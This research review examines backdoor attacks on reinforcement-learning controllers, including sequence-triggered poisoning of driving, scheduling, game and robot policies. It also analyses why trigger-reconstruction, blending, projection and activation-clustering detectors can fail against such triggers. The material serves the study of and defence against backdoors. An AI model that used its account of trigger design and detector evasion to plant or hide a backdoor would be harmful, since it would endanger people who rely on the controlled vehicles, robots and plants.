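At first, the backdoor often activated when it shouldn't have. An agent trained to react to two passing cars also reacted when only one car passed. Chen and colleagues therefore added recordings in which the victim drove correctly while the other cars' movements resembled the trigger but scored below −15. There were as many of these near misses as poisoned recordings.

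Without them, agents failed in 78 to 100 per cent of trips that contained a near miss. With them, agents failed in 0 to 13 per cent of such trips, no more often than the same agents failed in ordinary driving. The real triggers remained about as effective as before.

An agent can learn a shortcut instead of the full trigger and still look normal in a clean test. On the easy map, agents that reacted to every near miss of the two-car trigger had an average clean reward of 373, compared with 377 for agents trained on near misses. This matters for the experiments with the cloud scheduler and the StarCraft teams, which had no reported tests on near misses.

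The test of the improved agents was fairly easy, because it apparently reused the starting positions and speeds that produced the near misses for training. Movements that scored between −15 and 0, the closest to the real trigger, were in neither the training data nor the test. When Chen and colleagues raised the threshold to −10 to include closer near misses, the trigger's success on the easy map fell from 100, 100 and 90 per cent to 91, 90 and 79 per cent. In 2019, Yang and colleagues expected a trade-off of this kind.

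Chen and colleagues also estimated how often the triggers occur by chance in recorded US traffic. Synchronised passes by two cars made up 0.13 per cent of all passes, which they consider rare enough to keep the backdoor hidden. But at that rate, a car that others pass 20 times an hour would encounter one about every 38 hours of driving, and a fleet of 1,000 such cars would encounter 26 an hour. The estimate is rough because it rests on a sample of 50,000 records from 2005 and 2006, but a fleet with this backdoor would probably have unexplained crashes within its first day.

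### Most of the driving agents had no memory

The trigger is a movement, but four of the five agents that Chen and colleagues attacked choose each action from the current observation alone. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this as the classical approach to offline learning. The fifth agent, the constrained decision transformer (CDT), takes a window of past observations and actions as input. It has no hidden state, so its memory works like stacked observations.

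| Agent | Reads | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC (imitates the recorded driving) | Current observation | 33 → 90% | 45 → 71% | 35 → 31% |
| BC-Safe (imitates only safe driving) | Current observation | 35 → 92% | 48 → 73% | 36 → 71% |
| BCQ | Current observation | 0 → 69% | 28 → 83% | 37 → 78% |
| COptiDICE | Current observation | 0 → 100% | 15 → 100% | 33 → 100% |
| CDT | Window of past steps | 15 → 73% | 32 → 69% | 34 → 65% |

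The figures again show failed trips without and with the trigger. Chen and colleagues write that the failure rate rises to nearly 100 per cent, but this is true for COptiDICE on all maps and for the two imitation methods only on the easy map. On the hard map, the trigger didn't make BC fail more often, but it lowered the average reward from 219 to 193 and took the car much further from an honest agent's path.

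CDT was no more vulnerable than the other agents, even though it has access to the past. Chen and colleagues suspect that it resisted better because it chooses its actions partly at random, and *CORMA* (2026) also describes CDT as drawing its actions from a Gaussian distribution. The table can't isolate the effect of memory because CDT differs from the other agents in too many other ways.

The other four agents presumably detect the end of the movement. After two cars have passed, both are ahead of the victim, one on each side, and the distance sensors show this in a single observation. The poisoned action also starts only once the victim is more than 10 metres from another car. In practice, the trigger may therefore be close to the one in *Stop-and-Go*, which is a particular arrangement of cars at one moment.

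A failed experiment supports this reading. Chen and colleagues tried to tie the backdoor to cars passing at 60 mph, but it activated at anything from 25 to 80 mph, even after they added near misses at other speeds. The sensors measure the distance to other cars but not their speed, so an agent without memory couldn't have distinguished these speeds. The paper doesn't say which agent this test used, but its main experiments used COptiDICE. The study therefore provides strong evidence about near misses but much weaker evidence about sequence triggers.

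### Tests on physical robots

Chen and colleagues didn't test their attack on a physical car, and they knew of no such test in existing work. Researchers have since demonstrated backdoors on physical robots, but with triggers that fit into one observation, such as the printed patches on the TurtleBot3. *FlowHijack* (2026) demonstrated backdoors on a real Franka robot arm, with triggers such as an upside-down cup or an open drawer.

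That arm runs a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Attacks on such models have mostly used visible objects and marks as triggers. *TMT* (2026), which presents a detector for these models, gives examples of attacks triggered by a white patch, a box and a red dot. *TrustVLA* (2026) defends only against visual triggers that it can locate in the image.

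Other attacks involve time but do not require the robot to recognise a series of events. In *AttackVLA* (2025), a combined image and text trigger makes the robot carry out a long series of actions, so the sequence is in the response rather than the trigger. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) uses a slightly altered reading of the robot's initial joint position as the trigger, which the attacker feeds to the policy at every step.

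The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) has a category for temporal backdoors and includes an attack called SilentDrift. According to the survey, SilentDrift exploits *action chunking*, in which the policy plans a series of actions from one image and carries them out without using a new image. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, one chunk contains 50 actions. If the robot executes the whole chunk, a trigger visible for a single decision can affect 50 steps. Action chunking is therefore another way to get a persistent effect without a hidden state.

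None of the experiments described so far tested a sequence trigger on a controller for a power grid, water supply, building or industrial process, and none of the papers reports a sequence-triggered backdoor in a system in everyday use. Such cases may exist, since the papers are not surveys of industrial systems or incidents, but all the evidence for sequence triggers in policies with memory comes from simulations.

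### What simulators leave out

A real car may be unable to perform the trigger. In the five-step trigger of Yu and Liu, the attacker's car must go from less than 22 m/s to more than 29.5 m/s in one time step. If a step lasts one second, as their description of the roundabout attack implies, this requires an acceleration of at least 7.5 m/s². That rate would take a car from a standstill to 100 km/h in 3.7 seconds, and few road cars can reach it at motorway speed. The trigger for the two-way road ends with braking of at least 7.6 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop. Chen and colleagues partly avoid this problem because their rule-based drivers obey the simulator's vehicle dynamics.

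Sensor noise affects driving triggers too. The four-step highway trigger requires the attacker's car to be within 0.5 m/s of 25 m/s at one step and within 0.5 m/s of 20 m/s at another. If the victim's speed measurements had errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, an attacker driving at exactly those speeds would satisfy both conditions only 47 per cent of the time.

Chen and colleagues simulated fog by deleting 5 per cent of the distance readings, and rain by making the road slippery. With the trigger, COptiDICE failed in 89 per cent of trips in fog and 100 per cent in rain. The attack therefore still worked in both simulated conditions, but the simulator gave the agent ready-made distances. A real car has to detect and track other vehicles from raw sensor data, and it can lose track of one halfway through a manoeuvre.

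The physics of an industrial process smooths out fast patterns. Suppose the temperature in the chemical tank moves a tenth of the way towards its new equilibrium every minute. To raise the reading by 2 degrees in one minute, an attacker who controls the incoming liquid has to shift the equilibrium to 20 degrees above the current temperature. To lower the reading by 2 degrees in the next minute, the attacker has to shift the equilibrium to 20 degrees below the new temperature. Operators could easily notice such swings in the supply, even if the tank's readings looked normal. The policy also adjusts the heater, which disturbs the pattern. An attacker who can falsify the sensor signal has neither problem, but needs access to the sensor or its connection.

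Real plants and vehicles also have safety interlocks, which override the controller in dangerous situations. For example, a float switch could open an emergency drain when the tank's level reached 95 per cent, whatever the policy did with the main valve. An interlock might also have prevented the crash in *Stop-and-Go*. Half a second after the backdoored car began to accelerate, the gap was still about 1.2 metres. Braking at 3 m/s², about as hard as the controller without the backdoor did, would have slowed the car to the speed of the one ahead within 0.8 metres.

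An interlock protects only against the dangers its designers anticipated. The backdoor that brings back traffic jams brakes at 2.1 m/s², which is within the range of normal driving, so an emergency brake would not intervene.

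## Why reconstructing a single-step trigger can fail

An interlock only limits what a backdoor can do once it is active, so a buyer would rather find the backdoor before the policy goes into service. Most of the tools for this come from work on image classifiers. Several use *trigger reconstruction*, which tries to recover a suspect network's trigger by searching for an input that makes the network misbehave. Yu and colleagues, and Yu and Liu, both object that such tools are designed for isolated inputs, while their own triggers are spread over several. The objection is largely sound, but it has much less experimental support than later papers suggest.

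### How Neural Cleanse finds a patch

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) relies on the fact that pasting the attacker's small patch onto every photo is enough to make a backdoored classifier label them all as stop signs, whereas getting the same result from a clean classifier requires changing a large part of each photo.

The method needs the network's weights and a set of clean inputs. For one possible output y, it looks for a pattern Δ and a mask m, and pastes the pattern onto every clean input x:

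x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ Δ

Each entry of the mask lies between 0, which keeps the original pixel, and 1, which replaces it. An optimiser then adjusts m and Δ in small steps to minimise

Σ loss(f(x′), y) + λ · |m|

The sum runs over the clean inputs, and the same m and Δ have to work on all of them. The loss is small when the network f gives the output y. |m| is the sum of the mask's entries, so a larger λ penalises large patches more heavily.

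Neural Cleanse repeats this for every output and compares the mask sizes. Suppose nine of ten outputs need masks of around 100 pixels, with a median deviation of 10, and the tenth needs only 9 pixels. The tenth mask is 91 pixels below the median, and the method divides this distance by 1.4826 times the median deviation to get 6.1. A value above 2 counts as an outlier, so the tenth output is probably the attacker's target and the recovered patch is probably close to the trigger.

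### Three readings that pass one at a time

A simplified version of the tank shows how reconstruction can fail when the network has a memory. Its temperature sensor reports only +1 (one degree above target), 0 (on target) or −1 (one degree below). The backdoor shuts the drain valve for the rest of the batch after the readings +1, −1, +1 in successive minutes. Otherwise the valve depends only on the level. The policy's memory stores how many readings of the sequence have been matched so far, from 0 to 3. A mismatched reading resets this count to 1 if the reading is +1, and to 0 otherwise.

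| Minute | Reading | Tested alone, from a reset memory | In sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | progress 1, valve normal | progress 1, valve normal |
| 2 | −1 | progress 0, valve normal | progress 2, valve normal |
| 3 | +1 | progress 1, valve normal | progress 3, valve shut |

A tester who resets the memory before each reading can try every temperature at every level, and the policy will pass each time. Holding one temperature for many minutes doesn't help, because a constant +1 keeps the progress at 1 and any other constant reading keeps it at 0. A better optimiser wouldn't help either, because none of the inputs it is allowed to choose activates the backdoor.

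The last reading would have been enough if the memory had started at progress 2. The tester could therefore save the policy's memory many times during normal operation and start the tests from those saved memories. In the toy tank this would soon work, because +1 followed by −1 is common. It would take much longer with the four-job "and" trigger in the cloud scheduler. If job sizes are independent, only about one saved memory in 1.5 million would be a single job away from activation. At 10 to 30 jobs a second, such a memory comes up once every 14 to 41 hours, and the tester cannot tell which one it is.

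A tool that always starts from a reset memory may also fail to find a backdoor that a single observation can trigger. The grid-walking agents of Yang and colleagues seemed to miss the patch when their cell states had not yet settled, and the tool would test them in that condition.

### No single action to look for

Neural Cleanse also assumes that the attacker wants one particular output and that a network without a backdoor rarely gives this output after a small change to its input. Neither assumption suits a controller. The tank policy should shut the valve when the level is low, so an optimiser searching for an input that shuts it will find a low level reading, whether or not the policy has a backdoor. Small changes in input should also affect a controller's output, since a level of 61 per cent instead of 59 may be a good reason to open the valve.

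The outlier test can't work if the valve has only two settings. The two mask sizes are then equally far from their median, so both get a value of 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, however different they are, and neither can reach 2. The test also can't be applied to a humanoid with continuous joint movements, because there is no list of outputs to compare.

Many sequence attacks have no fixed target action. Yu and Liu's driving policy may brake, accelerate or change lanes, depending on which would cause a crash. In the cloud scheduler, the worst machine for a job depends on the current queues.

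A tool that checks only the next action can also miss harm that appears later. When the patch redirects a grid-walking agent from the right-hand corner to the left-hand one, the agent's next step may be upwards with or without the patch.

### A fixed change cannot create a pattern of differences

A patch works wherever the attacker pastes it, which is why Neural Cleanse can require one change to work on all inputs. The triggers in the cloud scheduler consist of differences between job sizes, and here a fixed change fails for a mathematical reason. If a tester adds the same amount δ to every job, the differences stay as they were:

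(d1 + δ) − (d0 + δ) = d1 − d0

Therefore, no value of δ can produce the trigger in a sequence that lacks it. The mask in Neural Cleanse instead mixes each job size with a fixed value, which multiplies every difference between job sizes by 1 − m and makes all jobs the same size at m = 1. The four-job trigger requires a jump of more than 90 units, so at m = 0.5 the original jump would have to be more than 180 units, which is over six standard deviations.

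A tester who changes only one job can create a large jump, but the other jobs must still fit the trigger formula. This requirement matters only if the scheduler learned the whole formula, which is uncertain without a near-miss test. If the scheduler learned to react to any large jump, one oversized job after almost any history would activate the backdoor, and a reconstruction tool that kept the previous job in memory could find the trigger.

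The tester can also give each step its own change, rather than using one fixed change, and optimise all the changes together. However, the tester must then search over whole sequences.

### STRIP and inputs that survive blending

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) checks inputs one at a time while the network is in use. It blends the photo being checked with many clean ones and measures how much the network's predictions vary. They vary widely for an ordinary photo, but if the photo contains a trigger patch that survives the blending, the network gives nearly all the blends the attacker's label.

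STRIP measures the variation as entropy. If 97 of 100 blends get one label and 3 get another, the entropy is 0.19 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. STRIP flags an input as suspicious if its entropy is unusually low.

Blending breaks a precise sequence trigger. The last two jobs in the earlier four-job trigger have sizes 251 and 234. If STRIP averages the last job with an ordinary one of size 200, the result is 217. The last drop is then 34 units, more than the formula's maximum of 25. A scheduler that had learned the formula would treat the blend as normal traffic, and its choices would vary as usual.

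In the toy tank, STRIP might detect the backdoor, but one minute too late. From minute 4, the valve stays shut however much STRIP changes the readings, so the entropy is zero. The readings that cause this alarm would contain no part of the trigger, so an investigator could not find it there. A policy without a backdoor would cause similar alarms, since it should also keep the valve shut for almost any blend of readings from a nearly empty tank. STRIP would also have to run each blend from the policy's current memory, because a reset would erase the progress that keeps the valve shut.

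The brief effects in the cloud scheduler are harder for STRIP to detect because a policy that is causing delays still has to respond to the queues.

### The projection defence and its guarantee

*Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence that filters observations without trying to identify the trigger. The defender records observations in a trigger-free environment and computes the directions in which they vary, called the safe subspace. During operation, the defence projects every observation onto this subspace before the policy receives it. If one corner of a game's screen never changes in normal play, a patch there lies outside the subspace and the projection removes it.

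The guarantee is that the protected policy's expected reward comes within ε of the optimum even when triggers appear. It has two main conditions. The trigger must change observations only in directions outside the safe subspace, and the defender must have enough clean observations to estimate that subspace. The number required grows in proportion to

D / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

where D is the number of values in an observation and γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁴ alone is 100 million. When *Plan2Cleanse* tested the defence on Atari games, it used 12,000 clean steps. The defence worked well there, but this is an experimental result that the theorem probably doesn't cover.

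A sequence trigger made of ordinary observations violates the first condition. Each job in the cloud trigger has a size that also occurs in normal traffic, so the projection leaves it unchanged. The projection also leaves an enemy marine at a normal distance unchanged.

Applying the projection to a window of several observations would not help the cloud scheduler. Four independent job sizes vary equally in all directions, with a variance of 400 in each, so the projection has no unused direction to remove.

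A window of readings is more promising for a tank, because the tank's level changes slowly. If two successive readings have a correlation of 0.95, their sum has 39 times the variance of their difference. A projection that removed the difference would flatten a sudden rise and fall. But the policy infers the unmeasured inflow from this difference, so the defence would also remove the information for which the policy needs its memory.

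### BIRD and SHINE

The main counter-evidence comes from two methods designed for reinforcement learning, BIRD (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) and SHINE (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024). *Plan2Cleanse* says that both handle backdoors triggered by an opponent's actions as well as those triggered by patches. Fang and colleagues write more cautiously that both methods "claim" to work with one agent or several.

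BIRD reconstructs a "pseudo-trigger" and compares the policy's rewards with and without it, checking for an unusual drop. The defender therefore doesn't need to know which action the attacker wants, which avoids one of the weaknesses of Neural Cleanse. BIRD then fine-tunes the policy to remove the backdoor.

SHINE starts with recordings of episodes in which the trigger occurred. It identifies the features of the observed states that led to the malicious actions, then retrains the policy to suppress the effect of those features. An operator may have such recordings after an incident, but a buyer testing a new policy usually won't.

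A tool that can reconstruct triggers based on an opponent's actions would not necessarily be able to reconstruct an ordered sequence. A single observation can show the bent arm from BackdooRL. An opponent that stands still produces nearly the same observation many times in a row, so a fixed change to the observations might imitate that trigger. Neither trigger requires the tool to find several different steps in the right order.

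*Plan2Cleanse* includes an independent test of BIRD, but only on Atari games with patch triggers. These are the average scores:

| Policy | Pong, with patch | Pong, no patch | Breakout, with patch | Breakout, no patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, no defence | 0.033 | 1.000 | 16.25 | 22.93 |
| Neural Cleanse | −0.037 | 0.867 | 6.45 | 8.22 |
| BIRD | 0.960 | 0.960 | 19.90 | 19.90 |
| Projection defence | 0.973 | 0.973 | 21.46 | 21.46 |

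BIRD and the projection defence restored most of the lost performance. Their scores and reported spreads are identical to the last digit with and without the patch, which would be surprising if these were separate measurements.

Neural Cleanse lowered the average in all four columns, although the drop in Pong with the patch is within the noise. It performed this poorly on a patch, the kind of trigger it was designed for, so a failure on a sequence trigger would not necessarily be due to the sequence. A fair test would first have to show that the tool can handle a patch in the same kind of policy.

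*Plan2Cleanse* also tried to include SHINE in its comparison, using SHINE's official Atari code and exchanging several emails with its first author about the settings. It left SHINE out because it could not reach the published performance. This is a reason for caution about SHINE's Atari results, though a different configuration could still explain the gap. The attempt concerned only Atari, so it provides no evidence either way about opponents' actions.

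### BIRD against the StarCraft backdoors

Fang and colleagues ran BIRD on nine of their own backdoored StarCraft agents, one for each combination of three maps and three training methods. BIRD detected two of them, the VDN agent on 3m and the MAPPO agent on 2s3z. With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate is about 3 to 60 per cent.

One or both of the two detections could be false alarms, because the study doesn't report running BIRD on teams without a backdoor. The detections also don't match the strength of the attacks. BIRD missed the QMIX agent on 3m, which made its team lose every battle after the trigger, but flagged the MAPPO agent on 2s3z, where the attack success rate was only 83 per cent.

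Fang and colleagues attribute the seven misses to timing. The malicious actions begin only after the trigger is complete, so the reward doesn't fall while the pseudo-trigger is present. This may be right, but the pseudo-trigger may instead have failed to activate the backdoor, which would explain the results equally well. The real trigger requires an enemy to move in and out within narrow ranges, and the pseudo-trigger could not produce that movement because it makes the same change to every observation. The researchers could test this by checking what the agent did in the steps after the pseudo-trigger. A late drop in performance would support their explanation, while normal behaviour throughout would suggest that the backdoor was never activated.

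The reward in StarCraft may also have made the backdoor harder for BIRD to detect. For each team, BIRD set its alarm threshold at the largest drop in reward without a pseudo-trigger, plus a standard deviation. The team earns points for damaging and killing enemies and for winning, and it gets zero when it loses. If BIRD measures the drop from one step to the next, normal play already produces a large drop whenever a kill is followed by a step with little or no reward. A team disrupted by the backdoor kills fewer enemies, so it has fewer of these drops. The backdoor mainly keeps the team from earning points, which a test for sudden losses can easily miss.

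### Which detectors researchers actually ran

Yu, Yan and Liu write that their kind of trigger has "proven" hard to detect with existing methods, and cite two earlier papers from their group. One of these, the paper on cloud scheduling, reports no detector test. It only argues that STRIP and Neural Cleanse are designed for isolated inputs, and adds that such defences had shown low accuracy in reinforcement learning, citing Kiourti and colleagues, whose trigger was a patch. Poor performance against patches would be a further reason not to rely on these defences, but it isn't evidence of how well they detect triggers made of sequences.

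The other citation is a 2023 journal article on autonomous driving. Two of its researchers, Yu and Liu, did test detectors in their 2022 driving paper, *Don't Watch Me*, but only spectral signatures and activation clustering, which examine the network's internal values and don't search for a trigger. They reject STRIP and Neural Cleanse with the same argument as the cloud paper, again without running them. The following table separates each study's measurements from its arguments about detectors that work on a policy's inputs.

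| Study | Input-side detectors run on sequence triggers | Basis for the claim that detectors fail |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, cloud scheduling | None | Argument, and a citation about patches |
| Yu and Liu, driving | None | Argument; measurements only for activation analysis |
| Yu, Yan and Liu, StarCraft | None | Citations |
| Fang and colleagues, StarCraft | BIRD | Measurement: seven misses in nine |

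The measured evidence therefore comes from only nine agents in one game, and the research group that ran the detector also made all the backdoors. None of the four studies tested Neural Cleanse, STRIP or the projection defence on a sequence trigger, so the case against these three is based on how they work. That case is strong if a tester applies them to one observation at a time from a reset memory, and weaker if the tester adapts them to saved memories or windows of observations.

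*Plan2Cleanse* also states that STRIP and the projection defence don't apply directly to triggers that extend over time. Its experiments with opponents' actions compare its own search only with random actions and PolicyCleanse, not with STRIP, the projection defence, BIRD or Neural Cleanse.

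## What activation analysis sees and misses

A recurrent policy that remembers a trigger has to store it somewhere, so a defender with access to the network's internal values may look for the backdoor there instead of in the inputs. The two standard methods, activation clustering and spectral signatures, were developed for classifiers in 2018. Neither could separate poisoned from clean samples in Yu and Liu's driving experiment.

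### Activation clustering

When a backdoored classifier sees a stop sign with a sticker on it, it gives the answer "speed limit", just as it does for a real speed limit sign, but for a different reason. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, expected this difference to show in the last hidden layer, just before the output. Their method has five steps:

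1. Train the network on the untrusted data, including any poison.
2. Run every training example through the network and record the values in the last hidden layer.
3. Sort the recordings by label, so that all the "speed limit" recordings are together.
4. Compress each recording to about ten numbers.
5. Split each label's recordings into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places two centres and assigns each recording to the nearer one.

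K-means always produces two clusters, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them contains poison. One clue is their relative size. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while in classes with 15 per cent poison the smaller cluster held about 15 per cent of the examples. Another clue is the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. It was usually higher for poisoned classes, but one class of traffic signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison. The most reliable test was to retrain the network without the suspicious cluster and use the new network to classify the excluded examples. For example, if those examples were labelled "speed limit" and the new network classifies most of them as stop signs, the labels were probably false.

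On handwritten digits with a 10 per cent poisoning rate, clustering the network's activations separated poisoned from clean examples with 99.97 per cent accuracy. Clustering the raw images reached only 58.6 per cent, so the separation came from what the network had learned.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also sort the recordings by label, but then look for the direction in which the recordings vary most. A small group of examples whose average lies far from the rest increases the variance in the direction of that group. The following example has five images with the same label and only two neurons. The last image is poisoned.

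| Image | Neuron values | After subtracting the average (1, 1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | 0.5 |
| Clean | (−1, 0) | (−2, −1) | 4.5 |
| Clean | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0.5 |
| Clean | (0, −1) | (−1, −2) | 4.5 |
| Poisoned | (5, 5) | (4, 4) | 32 |

The third column forms a matrix M with five rows and two columns. Multiplying its transpose by M gives

MᵀM = [22 20; 20 22]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The direction of greatest variation is this matrix's top eigenvector, v = (1, 1)/√2, which is also the top right singular vector of M. Each image's score is the square of its centred values multiplied by v. For the poisoned image, this is ((4 + 4)/√2)² = 32. The defender removes the images with the highest scores and retrains the network. Tran and colleagues remove 1.5 times as many examples as they think an attacker could have added.

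They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos with 5,000 training images per label, and added 250 poisoned images to one label. In one case, the backdoor worked on 89.8 per cent of test images. The method removed all but 7 of the poisoned images, and after retraining the backdoor no longer worked at all. In the worst case, 57 remained, too few for the backdoor to keep working.

Tran and colleagues also prove when the method must succeed:

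‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Here μ_D and μ_W are the averages of the clean and poisoned recordings, σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share. The theorem's guarantee requires the averages to be about 8 standard deviations apart with 10 per cent poison, and 17 apart with 2 per cent, which is roughly the share in the driving experiment. The method can still work with a smaller gap.

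### Three requirements that a controller may not meet

Both methods clean a training set, so the defender needs to have the poisoned examples, as a developer does after training a driving agent on recordings from a dishonest annotator. A buyer who runs a finished policy through ordinary tests lacks these examples, so the methods will only divide normal behaviour into two groups.

Both methods also need labels. In reinforcement learning, the training data contain rewards instead of correct answers, so a defender has to group the recordings by something else, such as the action the policy took. But a car brakes for red lights, cyclists and slow traffic, and these situations may form clusters of very different sizes even without a backdoor. Attacks without a fixed target action spread the poison over several groups, and they are a problem for Neural Cleanse too.

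Finally, the poisoned examples must look different from clean ones in the layer the defender examines. They sometimes do not, even with images. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and revealed which class contained the poison. The method flagged 135 images but caught no poisoned ones for most pairs of classes. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives single-pixel triggers on CIFAR-10 as another case of poor separation, although Tran and colleagues had removed some backdoors of that kind. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that when backdoors had arisen in normal training, silhouette scores overlapped for sets with and without backdoor samples.

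The negative result in the driving experiment therefore doesn't prove that the sequence was the problem. A patch trigger in the same policy would have been a useful comparison. Spectral signatures are still used for classifiers, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies them to models that process program code, again grouping the examples by label.

### Where and when to look in a recurrent policy

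The last observation of a sequence trigger may be ordinary, so the evidence lies in what the policy remembers from earlier steps. Activation clustering would be poorly suited to finding it because the method records only the last hidden layer. That choice improved its results on digits, but information in an LSTM's cell state may hardly show in later layers until the policy uses it.

The timing of the recording also matters. In the simplified tank, the trigger was a temperature reading of +1, then −1, then +1. After the first two readings, the policy's memory has recorded two matches, but it does the same in every normal batch that contains those two readings. The memory enters its malicious state only at the third reading, so a recording from the second minute can't reveal the backdoor.

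Once the sequence is complete, the internal values can show the trigger before the policy misbehaves. Yang and colleagues described backdoors that wait for a critical decision, and meanwhile only the memory differs from normal. The cloud scheduler leaves much less time for detection, because its malicious behaviour is so brief.

*Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (2020) used an LSTM's hidden states to locate trigger words and remove poisoned texts from a training set, without needing any trusted data. A trigger word is a single item that stands out by its effect on the network, but a sequence of ordinary job sizes may contain no such item.

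### A shift that disappears in the pool

A policy's memory also changes constantly in normal operation, and these changes can hide a backdoor if an investigator pools recordings from different times. Suppose the investigator records one entry of the tank policy's cell state in 100 batches, each 100 minutes long. The entry normally tracks the batch's progress, and its value at minute t is t/10 plus random variation with a standard deviation of 0.2. In ten of the batches, a trigger at minute 50 raises the value by 1 for the next 20 minutes.

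The investigator now has 10,000 values, and 200 of them (2 per cent) follow a trigger. All the values together have an average of 5.1 and a standard deviation of 2.9. Most triggered values lie between 6 and 8, as do ordinary values from minutes 60 to 80. K-means would separate early minutes from late ones. With one number per recording, the spectral score is the squared distance from the average. It is about 4 for a typical triggered value and about 24 for ordinary values at the start and end of a batch. Removing the 300 values with the highest scores would delete the first and last few minutes of many batches and leave every triggered value.

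| Comparison | Ordinary values | Triggered values | Typical spectral scores, ordinary and triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All minutes together | 0 to 10 | 6 to 8 | 8 and 4 |
| Minute 60 only | about 6.0 | about 7.0 | 0.05 and 0.85 |

If the investigator compares only the values from minute 60, the triggered batches are five standard deviations above the others. The investigator doesn't need to know when the trigger occurred, because they can repeat the comparison for every minute. Yang and colleagues used the same kind of alignment to find the cells that stored their agent's destination.

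Alignment works less well if normal batches differ a lot. If the value at minute 60 had a standard deviation of 1.5 across batches, the shift of 1 would again be hard to see. But if the batches differed by a constant offset, the investigator could look at changes from one minute to the next. The trigger causes a rise of 1.1 instead of 0.1, and ordinary changes have a standard deviation of only 0.28. A car's journey has no common clock, so the investigator would have to compare moments with similar traffic and a similar recent past.

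### Detecting a lava cross from the neurons

A detector trained only on normal behaviour needs no poisoned examples. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, built one for triggers that look like normal observations. To show why it was needed, they first planted a backdoor in an agent that plays the Atari game Breakout, using a missing tile in the wall of bricks as the trigger. The projection defence of Bharti and colleagues removed a white patch from the corner of the screen but left the missing tile visible, and the agent's performance did not recover. This is measured evidence that the defence is weak against triggers that look ordinary, although the trigger here is still a single observation.

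Vyas and colleagues used Ashcraft and Karra's lava grid for their own detector. The agent was a convolutional network trained with PPO, and they mention no recurrent part. The trigger was a cross of lava squares. When the cross was absent, the backdoored agent and one without a backdoor each succeeded in about 95 per cent of 1,000 episodes.

The researchers recorded 64 neurons in 10,000 episodes without a trigger to find each neuron's normal range. The best version of the detector treated the lowest and highest 2 per cent of values as abnormal. Even an ordinary observation puts two or three of the 64 neurons outside their range on average, so the detector raised an alarm only when the number of abnormal values exceeded a threshold. It caught 92 per cent of the episodes with a trigger and falsely flagged 3 per cent of those without one. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that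 a detector ranks a random triggered episode above a random normal one. The paper reports an AUC of 0.98 in its detailed results and 0.96 in its introduction.

These are good results for such a simple method, but they come from the best of nine detectors, each tested at 80 thresholds. A defender without triggered episodes could set the threshold to allow a chosen number of false alarms, but couldn't measure how many triggers the detector would catch. If one episode in 10,000 contained a trigger, the detector would also raise about 300 false alarms for every real one.

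It is also unclear how much of the signal comes from the backdoor. Vyas and colleagues found that many neurons responded differently when the agent saw the lava cross than when it saw its goal, but neurons in an agent without the backdoor might also distinguish these two scenes. Running the same comparison on that agent would settle this. Vyas and colleagues leave patterns over time to future work, and *Plan2Cleanse* lists their method as a defence against altered observations, not against another agent's series of actions.

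### Summarising memory as a few states

A recurrent network's memory can take too many values to inspect individually, but many of them have the same practical meaning. *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* (2019) summarized recurrent text classifiers as probabilistic finite automata, each a small set of states with a probability for each move between them. A person or a program can then follow, word by word, how the network approaches its answer. The paper used these summaries to flag adversarial texts, which are altered slightly to cause a wrong classification. In 2021, Fan and colleagues used a finite-state summary to look for backdoors in text classifiers.

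This approach suits sequence triggers because it describes how memory changes as well as what it contains at one moment. A good summary of the simplified tank policy would have four states, one for each number of matched readings, and an engineer would notice that once the policy reaches the last state, it stays there and keeps the valve shut.

That last state is hard to get into the summary. If the engineer builds the summary from recorded runs, it contains only states that the policy entered during those runs. The tank's trigger is short enough to occur by chance, but the four-job trigger in the cloud scheduler is far too rare for that. The level of detail also matters. A summary that merges all memories leading to the same action would merge the first three states of the tank policy, since the valve behaves normally in each. A more detailed summary would keep them separate but also include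 many states the policy uses to track the inflow.

The evidence for finite-state summaries comes from work on text, and they are not yet among the main defences for controllers. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) compares its method with eight earlier ones, none of which builds a finite-state summary.

### Policies with memory in the TrojAI rounds

TrojAI approached the problem differently. Its detectors had to decide whether a whole model contained a backdoor, and did not have to identify the moment when it became active. Four of its rounds used agents trained by reinforcement learning:

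| Round | Trigger | Does the agent need memory? |
|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld (July 2023) | All values in the observation rescaled or shifted | No |
| Randomized LavaWorld (August 2023) | A cross of five lava squares | No |
| Colorful Memory (September 2024) | A pattern of wall colours | Yes |
| Safety Gymnasium (October 2024) | Moving blocks that flank or follow the robot | No |

The Colorful Memory round used the T-junction maze with coloured walls, where the agent has to remember both the object and the trigger. Reese and colleagues expected this to make detection harder. Their example trigger is at the far end of the corridor, where the agent can probably see all of it at once. The round is therefore good evidence about persistent effects, but weaker evidence about ordered sequences. The moving blocks in the Safety Gymnasium round fit into a single sensor reading.

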